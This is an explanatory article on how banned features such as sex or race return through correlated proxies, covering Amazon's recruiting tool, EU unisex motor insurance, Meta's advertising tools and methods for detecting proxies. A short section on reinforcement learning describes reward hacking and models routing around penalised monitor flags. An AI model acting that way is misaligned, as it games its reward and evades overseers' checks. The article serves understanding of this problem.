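# Banned features that return through correlated substitutes in trained AI systems

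## Why deleting a feature does not delete what it stood for

Feature substitution occurs when developers delete or penalise a feature to remove an unwanted property from an AI system, such as unequal treatment of men and women, but the system learns to use correlated features instead. The unwanted property then survives. This is an old problem in lending, insurance and hiring, where the law often forbids decisions based on attributes such as race or sex. It also arises in image classifiers and language models, where the unwanted property may be a shortcut or a form of cheating.

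Amazon's developers met this difficulty in a recruitment tool that the company later abandoned. Dastin (2018) described the project in a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people who knew it. From 2014 a team built models that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had found that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", for instance in the name of a chess club, and gave lower ratings to applicants who had attended either of two women's colleges.

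Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but Dastin's sources said this did not rule out the models sorting candidates in some other discriminatory way. The team had built 500 models, which covered some 50,000 terms from past résumés, so there were many other ways this could happen. One source said that the technology favoured verbs more common on the résumés of male engineers, such as "executed" and "captured". Dastin does not say whether this preference arose before or after the edit. The episode is therefore evidence of a risk that the developers could not rule out, but it does not prove that substitution occurred. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

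### What developers ban and what they want gone

A banned feature is a measurable input, output trait or internal signal that developers delete, forbid or penalise. In the Amazon case, it was the word "women's". The target property is the underlying property that the developers want the ban to remove, which in this case was the preference for male candidates. A substitute is a feature that correlates with the banned one and through which the target property persists after the ban. The verbs on male engineers' résumés could have been substitutes.

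The gap between a banned feature and the target property also appears in law. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that data-driven decisions expose a tension between two theories of antidiscrimination law. Anticlassification holds that the wrong is sorting people by a protected trait, while antisubordination holds that it is keeping a disadvantaged group down. A company that deletes the sex column from its data has satisfied anticlassification but may have done nothing about subordination.

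Computer scientists call this kind of deletion "fairness through unawareness", and few of them defend it as a sufficient safeguard. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) called it ineffective because of redundant encodings, which the paper defines as ways of predicting a protected attribute from other features. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had already listed redundant encoding among the practices that a fair system must prevent, describing it as replacing the explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. The familiar example is redlining, in which lenders refuse whole neighbourhoods because the residents are mostly poor or people of colour.

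Their newer example was a person's online history. They wrote that deleting the Facebook fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" almost surely does not hide homosexuality. An informal study had found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends were enough to predict his own. Such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists, which makes it hard to list the features a ban should cover.

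### Three conditions for substitution

A trained system replaces a banned feature with substitutes when the training score still rewards the target property, other features carry the same information, and the check covers only the named feature.

The reward for bias usually comes from the data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, recounts how a British medical school developed a program in the 1980s to sort its applications. The program learned from earlier admission files, in which staff had apparently favoured men and people without an immigrant background, and it reproduced their choices. When a model is scored on its agreement with such files, bias raises its score. Optimisation pressure is the improvement in training score that a system still gets from having the target property, which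 here is bias. Removing a column from the files leaves this pressure in place because the past decisions still define the correct answers.

Information about the banned feature can be contained in one other feature or spread across many. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of how researchers use the term "proxy", Tschantz (2022) calls a feature's ability to stand in for another its capacity, and treats it as a matter of degree. Music interests might stand in for race, as might a combination of features that each look harmless alone. Tschantz warns that capacity is so common that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse a great many features of having it.

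In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models on five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images without giving them the protected attribute as an input. They changed a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes in the training data to unfavourable ones, so that training rewarded bias. They also varied the strength of the proxies, either by adding a noisy copy of the protected attribute or by removing its strongest predictors, and then measured fairness on unaltered test data. Biased outcomes combined with proxies could reduce fairness far more than a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group, the cause that earlier research had emphasised. The biases were artificial and the models had no fairness component, so the sizes of the effects need not carry over to real systems. The pattern is still what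 one would expect if models discriminate when training rewards it and correlated features make it possible.

A developer who confirms that the sex column is gone has checked that the ban was followed, but not whether it achieved its purpose. Hardt and colleagues proposed testing the model's predictions instead. Their criterion, equalized odds, requires that predictions not depend on group membership among people with the same true outcome. This test needs data on group membership, so a company that has erased the column from all its records can no longer run it. The test also accepts any model that perfectly matches the recorded outcomes, even if past prejudice shaped those records.

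Even a test of results can be too narrow. Dwork and colleagues imagine a rule that people with HIV must see an advertisement as often as the general population does, and an advertiser who is really interested in people who have developed AIDS. The advertiser can satisfy the rule by showing the advertisement to most people with AIDS and few others with HIV. The overall rate for people with HIV then matches the general population's, but the advertiser is still targeting people with AIDS.

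### A worked example

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and an outcome equals 10 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 0. A model that receives group membership as an input predicts every outcome correctly. The developers then delete that input. The remaining inputs include a harmless-looking marker, Z, which 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have.

Of the people with Z, 80% belong to group 1, so their average outcome is 8. Of those without it, 20% belong to group 1, and their average is 2. A model that minimises squared error therefore predicts 8 with Z and 2 without. The average prediction for each group follows:

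- group 1: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8
- group 0: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2

The gap is 3.6, or 36% of the original 10. This share is the square of the correlation between Z and the group, 0.6, because the correlation reduces the gap twice. First, Z is an imperfect sign of the group, so the predictions with and without Z are 6 apart instead of 10. Second, the rates at which the two groups have Z differ by 60 percentage points, so the gap between the groups' average predictions is 60% of 6, or 3.6.

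The example also shows how much the model gains by using Z. Without the group or Z, it can do no better than predict 5 for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 25. With Z, the error falls to 16. Training will push the model towards that lower error where possible, and in this example the entire reduction comes from treating the groups differently.

Further markers bring back more of the gap. If a second marker has the same frequencies and is independent of Z within each group, the model predicts about 9.4 for people with both markers, 5 for people with one and 0.6 for people with neither, and the gap rises to 5.3. Five such markers restore 81% of the original gap, and ten restore 95%. Weak markers add up too. A marker that appears in 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 restores only 4% by itself, so a reviewer might reasonably allow it, but 25 independent markers of that strength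 restore about 56%. In general, the share that returns equals the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining features jointly predict. Markers that largely repeat one another add little, and an exact copy adds nothing. A list of 50,000 résumé terms can contain many weak signals that do not repeat one another.

Deletion helped in this example, cutting the gap from 10 to 3.6, but it does not always help. In a toy model of hiring from Gradient Institute's *Ignorance isn't bliss*, removing gender and leaving only experience lowered accuracy from 77% to 74% and reduced the share of women among those selected. This is probably because a model with both inputs can weigh the same years of experience differently for men and women, while a model with experience alone must apply one standard to everyone. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*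 (2025) notes the same criticism in the wider literature, that unawareness is unreliable and may also lower predictive performance for every group.

### How training finds a substitute

A training program optimises a model by changing its many adjustable values, called parameters, in small steps that improve a score. In supervised learning, each example comes with a correct answer, and the score is a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the answers. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, then moves the parameter slightly that way. The calculation does not take into account what a feature means to people, so if Z lowers the loss, the model comes to depend on Z even if nobody intended it.

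In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more probable. This doesn't require a list of correct answers. Researchers call the model a policy because it defines a probability π(y | x) for every possible answer y to each prompt x. When no simple program can score the answers, developers use a reward model trained on human or AI preferences. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure.

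To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers often add a penalty for distance from the starting model π₀. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers the policy produces, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An answer that is now twenty times as probable as at the start contributes a log ratio of about 3. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of why it moves. A substitute that was already common in the starting model's answers adds little to the penalty.

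Reinforcement learning also makes more substitutes available. A classifier can use only the features already present in its inputs, but a policy writes its own answers and can learn to produce traits that were rare in the audit distribution, the fixed set of examples on which developers tested the reward. After developers add a penalty on long answers, a reward model may look sound on those examples and still give high scores to a confident tone.

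Other checks read a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from these activations, such as whether a statement is false. A monitor is a probe or a second model that flags unwanted behaviour during training or use. Some monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. A monitor does not influence what the model learns if developers only record what it flags. Once they lower the reward for flagged behaviour, whatever the monitor detects becomes a banned feature, and the three conditions apply to it as they do to a column in a table.

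### Failures of a ban that are not substitution

Sometimes a ban never takes effect. A second copy of the sex column may still reach the model under another name, or a penalty may be too small to change the model's behaviour. Measuring the banned feature after the ban distinguishes these cases from substitution, in which the feature has disappeared or declined but the target property persists.

A model may also rely on a correlated feature that it would have used without the ban. Tschantz gives the example of ridge regression, which tends to spread its weight over every available feature that correlates with the outcome. The target property survives in such a model, but the ban did not cause the model to rely on the proxy. Only a comparison with a model trained before the ban can show this. In the worked example, the comparison is clear because a model with access to the group has no use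 for Z. The Amazon case has no such comparison, and the models may have favoured "executed" all along.

An employer might also evade a ban on purpose by searching the data for an obscure proxy for race and building hiring rules on it. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, called this masking and considered it less worrying than unintended discrimination. Discrimination is already so hard to prove, they argued, that a prejudiced employer gains little from hiding it this way, while unintended discrimination is likely to be far more common and easier to overlook. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, explain why proxy discrimination doesn't require intent. When group membership helps to predict something a firm legitimately wants to know, the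 firm can profit from a proxy without knowing why it works.

A correlated feature that is relevant in its own right is the hardest to tell apart from a substitute. The testimony describes Evolv, a company whose software estimated how soon employees would leave. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because residential segregation ties distance to race. Other companies kept it, which was defensible because a long commute may wear people down whatever their race. Prince and Schwarcz would call the use of distance proxy discrimination only if distance is useful at least partly because it disadvantages the protected group.

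One way to test whether a feature has predictive value beyond revealing the group is to compare people within the same group. In the worked example, Z predicts nothing among people of the same group, so all its value comes from revealing the group. Distance would probably still predict departures among employees of the same race. Formal tests for proxies in insurance pricing refine this kind of comparison. Many features will both reveal the group and have predictive value of their own. For those, Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation with group membership must be before it is worrying, or how relevant a feature must be before an employer may use it despite that correlation.

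## Insurance prices after sex was banned as a rating factor

Motor insurers sort drivers by rating factors, such as age, type of car and annual mileage, that help predict the cost of their claims. Until 2012 many European insurers also used sex, charging young men more than young women because they classed young men as the greater risk. A court ruling then banned sex as a rating factor across the EU but left insurers free to use many factors that correlate with it.

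The ruling concerned Article 5(2) of Directive 2004/113, the EU law on equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services. This exception let member states permit different premiums for men and women if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' case summary, *CJEU*, the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that relied on the exception. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* of 1 March 2011 declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012 because an exception to equal treatment could not run without a time limit, not because the statistics were inaccurate.

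The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still allow factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) points out that the guidelines explain this condition only in words and give no method for measuring it. An insurer could therefore delete sex from its pricing formula and refit the rest. The banned feature was sex, and the target property was any resulting price difference. The insurance literature calls possible substitutes proxies.

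### British premiums after December 2012

Early figures suggest that the gap between men's and women's premiums in the UK almost closed. The price comparison site Uswitch (2013) compared quotes for over 20,000 drivers from before and after the ban took effect, and found that the gap had shrunk from 14% to 2% in about a month. Average premiums fell by 6% for men and rose by 8% for women, with increases of 50% for women aged 17 and 18. ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* reports a smaller change in the same direction from a survey by the AA, a motoring organisation. Among drivers aged 17 to 22, premiums rose by about 12% for women and stayed roughly the same for men.

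Other comparison sites found a much larger gap, which later grew. In January 2013, when Uswitch put the gap at 2%, the average policy on Comparethemarket cost £591.70 for men and £493.88 for women, a difference of almost 20%. By the summer of 2017 the averages were £821 and £649, according to *Men pay 27% more for car insurance despite EU gender rules*. About eight years after the ban, MoneySuperMarket analysed nearly 15 million enquiries and found averages of £581 for men and £460 for women, according to *Men 'pay £121' more for car insurance than women*. Confused.com's figures, in Auto Express' *Men pay £101 more for car insurance than women*, imply that its gap had grown from £81 to £101 in a year. Zego's *Gender & Car Insurance Statistics in the UK* (2025) cited averages of £826.51 for men and £664.16 for women, a difference of about 24%.

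These averages do not show that insurers used other factors as substitutes for sex, because each site's male and female customers may have had different cars, jobs and driving records, and the mix may have changed from year to year. A Comparethemarket spokesman, quoted in loveMONEY's *EU Gender Directive*, attributed the gap to men's higher accident rates and to the larger number of men who drive business and commercial vehicles. He said the ban had ended default discounts for women, but insurers' risk models meant "the result is largely the same". The Association of British Insurers said its members followed the directive, and it pointed to factors such as type of car, mileage and claims history.

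Premiums in this period may also have reflected risk poorly. Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen (2016), in *More for less?*, found that in 2012 and 2013 British insurers charged more for third-party cover, which pays only for damage to others, than for comprehensive policies that include it. They concluded that this market was much less sophisticated than economic theory assumes. Average prices could therefore have changed around the ban for reasons other than insurers removing sex from their risk models.

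People have most often suspected occupation of replacing sex as a rating factor. MoneySuperMarket found that men were 84% more likely than women to work in jobs whose average premium was £500 or more. Professional footballers, 96% of whom were men, paid £2,166 on average. But an occupation's average premium also depends on other things about the people in it, such as their ages and cars, so these averages do not measure how much insurers charge for the job itself.

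The rating agency Fitch disagreed that occupation was a proxy for sex. Its argument, reported in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, drew on a 2011 Confused.com survey. Harbour pilots, most of them men, received lower quotes than state-enrolled nurses, most of them women. Owners of mobile discos, who probably drive late at night when fatal accidents are most common, received the highest quotes. This is good evidence that occupation can predict risk for reasons unrelated to sex. It is weaker evidence about the effects of the ban, because in 2011 insurers could still use sex directly and did not need a proxy. Measuring those effects requires comparing the prices attached to nursing or building work before and after the ban.

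Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* reports that drivers who gave their title as "Mr" received higher quotes than others of the same age. Their quotes averaged over £1,100 at age 30 and under £500 at age 60. The comparison sites Confused.com and Quotezone told Which? that insurers do not use the title directly. If so, the title is not itself the substitute, and the difference comes from other characteristics that vary between male and female applicants. Some of these may be legitimate risk factors, so the raw comparison again does not show whether insurers' models use substitutes for sex.

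### Averaging out the banned variable

Measuring how much of a price difference comes from proxies requires knowing what prices would be if sex had no effect and every other factor kept only its own effect. Aseervatham and colleagues took a method for this from the economists Pope and Sydnor, who published it in 2011. The analyst fits a full model, including the banned variable, then averages its predictions over that variable. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) explains that the actuarial researchers Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich proposed the same kind of procedure for insurance.

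Let μ(x, s) be the expected cost of claims for a driver of sex s whose other characteristics are x. A model that has lost the sex column, but is otherwise as accurate as possible, charges

Σₛ μ(x, s) × Pr(s | x)

while the averaged price is

Σₛ μ(x, s) × Pr(s)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. After deletion, the model in effect uses x to estimate how likely the driver is to be a man, and weights the prices for men and women by that estimate. The averaged price uses the same proportion of men for everyone, so x cannot affect the price by revealing the driver's sex.

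In the earlier example with two equally sized groups, the averaged price is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for everybody, with or without the marker Z, so the gap between the groups disappears.

The result changes if Z itself affects costs. Suppose having Z adds 2 to anyone's cost. The averaged price is then 7 with Z and 5 without. Because 80% of group 1 but only 20% of group 0 have Z, the groups pay 6.6 and 5.4 on average, a gap of 1.2. Deleting the group column would instead give prices of 10 with Z and 2 without, and a gap of 4.8. Averaging removes the 3.6 that comes from using Z to guess the group and keeps the 1.2 that comes from Z's own effect. It therefore fits the Commission's test of a "true risk factor" well, but it does not guarantee men and women equal average premiums.

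Aseervatham and colleagues applied the comparison to the 2011 prices of a German motor insurer. They used liability policies with a single driver, covering about 25,000 men and 13,000 women. The claims data were too sparse to recover the insurer's risk model, so they worked from the premiums instead, assuming that the original prices came from a sound analysis of risk. They estimated prices with sex included, with sex deleted, and with sex averaged out. They therefore predicted how a ban would change one insurer's prices, but did not observe prices after 2012.

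In the full model, women aged 21 to 25 paid €129 less than comparable men. Men and women aged 26 to 65 paid roughly the same, and at older ages women paid more, for example €37 more at 71 to 75. For the middle age groups, deleting sex from the model gave almost the same prices as averaging over it. The two methods gave different prices for young and old drivers, and the difference was largest for young women, who kept part of their discount when sex was only deleted. For most drivers, then, deletion would have come close to removing the effect of sex.

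Engine power is a likely substitute for sex among young drivers. Men aged 21 to 25 drove cars averaging 78 kilowatts, against 59 for women. The correlation with sex was about 0.31, the strongest the study found among the main factors. In a simulation, Aseervatham and colleagues varied the correlation between sex and one other factor, and measured how much of the direct difference between men and women returned after sex was removed. At a correlation of 0.6, about 30% returned, close to the 36% in the two-group example. At 0.31 the same arithmetic gives only about 9%, or some €12 of the €129, if engine power is the only correlated factor and the model prices this age group separately. Several factors together could restore more, and insurers can easily strengthen the effect by letting the weight on engine power or mileage vary with age.

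Aseervatham and colleagues also found that deleting sex hardly affected how well the model reproduced the insurer's prices. The correlation between predicted and actual premiums fell only from 0.838 to 0.836, which they took as further evidence that other variables can capture part of the effect of sex. However, sex made little difference to prices in the large middle age groups, so removing it would hardly have affected predictions there even without proxies. The comparison with averaged prices is better evidence.

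### What the remedy costs

Averaging usually predicts claims less accurately than deletion, because deletion leaves some information about sex in the model. In the original two-group example, averaging loses all the reduction in error from using Z. An insurer that only has to avoid the direct use of sex therefore has a commercial reason to choose deletion. The averaging weights must also match the insurer's actual mix of customers, or premiums may not cover claims, and that mix can change when prices do.

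The insurer must also know its customers' sex, even though the law forbids pricing by it. According to Burning Cost (2026), a software blog on insurance pricing, many UK insurers have removed sex from their training data and so can no longer fit the full model. The blog describes a 2025 paper by Tianhe Zhang, Suhan Liu and Peng Shi as extending the averaging method to this situation.

Supporters of averaging weigh these drawbacks against those of banning more variables. Washington State's regulators, for example, have tried to ban credit scores in insurance. City, University of London presents averaging as a way to keep using credit scores and postcodes to predict risk without letting them act as proxies for a protected characteristic. Aseervatham and colleagues cite earlier industry studies that found banning every factor correlated with sex would be very expensive.

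Averaging uses sex to fit the model but not to quote a price, so everyone with the same x receives the same quote. Tschantz mentions a wider family of such methods, called disparate learning processes, in which the training algorithm receives a sensitive attribute but the finished model does not. A developer could go further and use this approach to force the average prices of men and women to be equal. A serious objection is that the finished model does not receive sex as an input, so it can move men's average price relative to women's only through features that correlate with sex, whether or not those features are related to risk.

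Suppose group 1 is men and the averaged prices are those above, 7 with Z and 5 without. Suppose also that 80% of men and 20% of women have large feet, and that shoe size has no effect on claims. A discount of 2 for large feet would cancel the remaining gap of 1.2 between men's and women's average prices. But a man with small feet would then pay 2 more than a man with large feet who poses the same risk, and women with large feet would get a discount meant for men. Taking 1.2 off every man's price would equalise the averages without these arbitrary differences, but the ban forbids it because it openly sets prices by sex. So keeping the banned variable out of the finished model can make treatment within each group less fair.

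### Finding a proxy inside a model

An auditor with access to a pricing model may want to know which part of it acts as a proxy. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, break a model into its intermediate calculations and look for any that both correlate strongly with the protected attribute and influence the output. Both conditions are needed because a calculation can influence the output without having any connection with race, and information that reveals race can be used in a way that doesn't depend on it. For example, a bank that picks postcodes in a way unrelated to race is not using postcodes as a proxy for race.

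They measure association by how well the component C and the protected attribute S predict each other:

association = 1 − [H(C | S) + H(S | C)] / H(C, S)

Here H(C | S) is the uncertainty about C once S is known, and H(C, S) is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Prediction has to work in both directions because a large enough set of inputs can together predict almost any protected attribute, so most models would fail a one-way test. To measure influence, the auditor replaces a person's value of C with that of a randomly chosen person and calculates how often the output changes. A component counts as a proxy if both its association with S and its influence pass chosen thresholds.

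This procedure can catch discrimination that a test of results misses. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that infers race from postcodes and favours white applicants, but hides this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and are unlikely to accept. The offers no longer correlate with race, yet the bank's calculation still separates postcodes by race and affects who gets an offer.

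The search examines one expression at a time, however, so it can miss many weak proxies that act together. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, dealt with this problem for models that add up weighted inputs. Their components can include any fraction, from none to all, of each input's contribution to the prediction. For such a component C,

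association = Cov(C, S)² / (Var(C) × Var(S))

influence = Var(C) / Var(prediction)

Inputs that each fall below a threshold can form a proxy together. Suppose a linear model gives equal weight to the 25 weak markers from the earlier example. Each marker has an association of 0.04 and an influence of 0.02, but their sum has an association of about 0.5 and an influence of 1. Yeom and colleagues find such combinations by solving an optimisation problem. A faster, approximate version can rule out proxies above the thresholds, but it sometimes reports proxies that don't exist.

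Neither test separates a factor's own effect on costs from what it reveals about the group. In the example where Z adds 2 to costs, deletion gives prices of 2 + 8Z and averaging gives 5 + 2Z. By Yeom and colleagues' measures, Z has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1 in both models, although only the deletion model uses Z to guess the group. Datta and colleagues therefore assume that human experts decide whether each detected use is acceptable, and Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt an input whose use is a business necessity.

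Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination by cause instead of correlation. The analyst draws a graph of which variables affect which others and labels some of them as proxies. A prediction R is free of discrimination through a proxy C if setting C to a different value would not change the distribution of R:

Pr(R | do(C = c)) = Pr(R | do(C = c′)) for all values c and c′

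The "do" means changing C itself, rather than comparing people who already have different values of it. Suppose a certain occupation makes people drive 3,000 kilometres more a year, and the premium rises by €7 for every 1,000 kilometres. If occupation is deleted from the model, it still adds €21 to the premium through mileage. To satisfy the definition while still using mileage, the model must include occupation and subtract €21 for it. The test of Yeom and colleagues might flag that subtraction as a proxy, since it correlates with sex and changes the price, even though the model needs it to satisfy the causal definition.

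This definition permits sex to influence mileage by other routes. Under a stricter criterion in the same paper, every path from the protected attribute to the prediction is suspect unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, whose dependence on the attribute the analyst accepts as fair. Fitch's defence of occupation amounts to calling it a resolving variable, while critics would call it a proxy. More data on premiums may not settle this dispute because, as Kilbertus and colleagues proved, two causal graphs can produce exactly the same data when only one of them contains unresolved discrimination. The analyst therefore has to defend the graph on other grounds.

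### Legal limits on correlated factors

Under UK law, a factor can be unlawful for insurers to use even if it accurately predicts claims. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned after the ruling that relying on a direct proxy for sex, such as shoe size, would be unlawful. It considered occupation a harder case. If insurers charged builders more because they had more crashes, the higher price could still be indirect discrimination, because more men than women are builders.

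Similar questions arise over ethnicity. The consumer charity Citizens Advice has raised concerns that people pay more for motor insurance in areas where more residents come from ethnic minorities. Its *What to do about discriminatory pricing* argues that insurers must explain and justify unequal outcomes or risk illegal indirect discrimination. It bases this argument on the Equality Act 2010 and the Consumer Duty, a set of standards from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA. Insurers, rather than customers, would then have to prove that a factor is legitimate.

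The FCA has since studied how motor premiums relate to local ethnicity in England and Wales, using data on policies, premiums, and actual and expected claims costs. With cost data, a regulator can check whether a difference in price matches a difference in risk, which isn't possible with the comparison sites' averages. But even an exact match would not rule out a proxy. In the original two-group example, prices based on Z match average costs exactly, although Z only reveals the group.

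## Meta's advertising system after demographic inputs were removed

Advertisers on Facebook can upload a list of people, such as their existing customers, and ask the company to find similar users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to stop using sex, age and several other attributes to find these users when an advertisement offered housing, a job or credit. Outside researchers could run the old and new tools side by side, a direct comparison that the British insurance figures don't allow. In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, agreed to a different remedy, which was to measure who saw each housing advertisement and correct the delivery.

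### The 2019 settlement and Special Ad Audiences

The original tool, Lookalike Audiences, matches an advertiser's list to Facebook accounts, then selects between 1% and 10% of a country's population who share "common qualities" with the people on the list. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for discrimination under the US Fair Housing Act. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) quotes the settlement reached a year later. For housing, job and credit advertisements, the tool would no longer consider the profile fields for age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" or zip code. It could still consider country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook named the modified tool Special Ad Audiences and said it looked for similarities in online behaviour and activity.

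The list of deleted fields does not include race. Meta's user database holds no information on race, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consultancy Guidehouse on the later remedy. The settlement could therefore delete only proxies for race, such as zip code.

Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether the deletions made audiences less skewed. They used public voter records from New York and North Carolina, which give each voter's sex and age and, in North Carolina, race, to build lists with a known make-up, such as 10,000 women. They gave each list to both tools, requested the smallest audience available, 1% of the US population, and showed both audiences the same advertisement for Google's search engine. Facebook then reported the sex and age of the people who saw it.

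Facebook does not report race or party, so the researchers estimated them from the audience sizes it quotes to advertisers. They built audiences from 10,000 Black or white voters, then checked how many people from much larger lists of Black and white voters each audience contained. In one case, excluding the large white list cut an audience from 397,000 to 360,000, so the audience contained 37,000 people from that list, or 46% of the 81,000 on it whom Facebook could reach. The researchers used the same method with registered Democrats and Republicans.

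| Source list | Measure | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among those who saw the advertisement | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among those who saw the advertisement | over 99% | over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of the large Black / white lists in the audience | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| White voters | Share of the large Black / white lists in the audience | 16.9% / 42.0% | 10.4% / 35.8% |
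| Democrats | Share of the large Democratic / Republican lists in the audience | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
| Republicans | Share of the large Democratic / Republican lists in the audience | 28.1% / 50.0% | 25.0% / 47.0% |

The results for age were similar. When the source list contained only people aged 18 to 24, the people reached through either tool had an average age of about 22. When it contained only people aged 65 and over, the averages were between 57 and 63.

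Deleting the fields made the audiences slightly less skewed by sex. It did not make the audiences in the table less skewed by race. The gap for the list of Black voters was 45 percentage points with the ordinary tool and 50 with the modified one, Special Ad Audiences. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists of each race, the modified tool's audiences were slightly less skewed than the ordinary tool's. The evidence is weaker for race and party than for sex and age, because most people in these audiences were not on the North Carolina lists.

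The researchers also posed as an employer seeking people similar to its staff. They generated every @fb.com email address with two to five letters before the @ sign. Facebook matched about 11,000 of these to accounts, and the researchers built a Special Ad audience from these presumed Facebook employees. Of the people in this audience who saw a job advertisement, 88% were men and 48% were men aged 25 to 34, compared with 54% and 15% for an audience built from random phone numbers.

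These comparisons show that the skew remained after the demographic fields were deleted. They don't show which features produced it, because the researchers could see only the tools' results. The ordinary tool may already have relied mostly on behaviour, in which case the deleted fields added little. Sapiezynski and colleagues considered the result a natural consequence of how such systems work, and did not think that Facebook had broken the settlement or built the tool incorrectly.

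### How similarity in behaviour rebuilds an attribute

The tool looks for differences between people on the advertiser's list and other users. If everyone on the list is a woman, anything more common among women than men helps to separate the two groups. The tool will therefore find these redundant encodings of sex even without the sex field.

Selecting only the most similar users makes this effect much stronger. Suppose the 25 weak, independent markers from the earlier example are habits on Facebook, each found in 60% of women and 40% of men, and the tool selects users who have at least 20 of them. About 3% of women qualify, but only about 1 in 19,000 men. The resulting audience contains about 1.5% of all users and is more than 99% female, even though each habit is only weakly related to a person's sex. Facebook's actual method is not public, but its tools also use many signals to select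 a small part of the population.

This is a problem for rules that examine inputs one at a time. In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that a company whose model produces unequal results could defend itself by showing that the model's inputs were not substitutes or close proxies for protected characteristics, and that the model predicted something legitimate. Each of the 25 habits might pass such a test, so Sapiezynski and colleagues called the approach flawed.

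Facebook delivered job advertisements unevenly by gender even when the audience was balanced. The researchers advertised different jobs to the Special Ad audience built from random phone numbers. The advertisement for supermarket jobs went to women 72% of the time, while the one for jobs in artificial intelligence went to men 66% of the time. Facebook's delivery system estimates how relevant each advertisement is to each user. It can therefore introduce a skew after the advertiser has chosen an audience, which changes to Special Ad Audiences could not correct.

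### The 2022 settlement

The US government sued Meta on 21 June 2022. The complaint alleged that the look-alike tool and the delivery algorithms both relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department finalizes compliance metrics for Meta's (formerly Facebook) target advertising system* (2023). Meta denied wrongdoing, Reuters (2022) reported, but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty.

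The court approved the settlement on 27 June. The Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists the settlement's main terms. Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements and could not offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce differences in delivery.

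In a blog post about the new system, Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how advertisements reached different groups even when advertisers could not target by gender, age or zip code.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system compares two distributions for each advertisement. The eligible share of a group is its share of all the advertising impressions that people within the advertiser's targeting criteria received on Meta over the previous 30 days. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one user. The delivered share is the group's share of this advertisement's own impressions. Then

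variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

where the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. This is the fraction of impressions that would have to move from women to men to remove the difference. The word "variance" does not have its usual statistical meaning here.

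Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and zip codes, using US census statistics. The 2019 settlement had removed several fields, including zip code, but Meta needed zip codes to measure the problem under the new remedy, much as insurers need data on sex to average out its effect.

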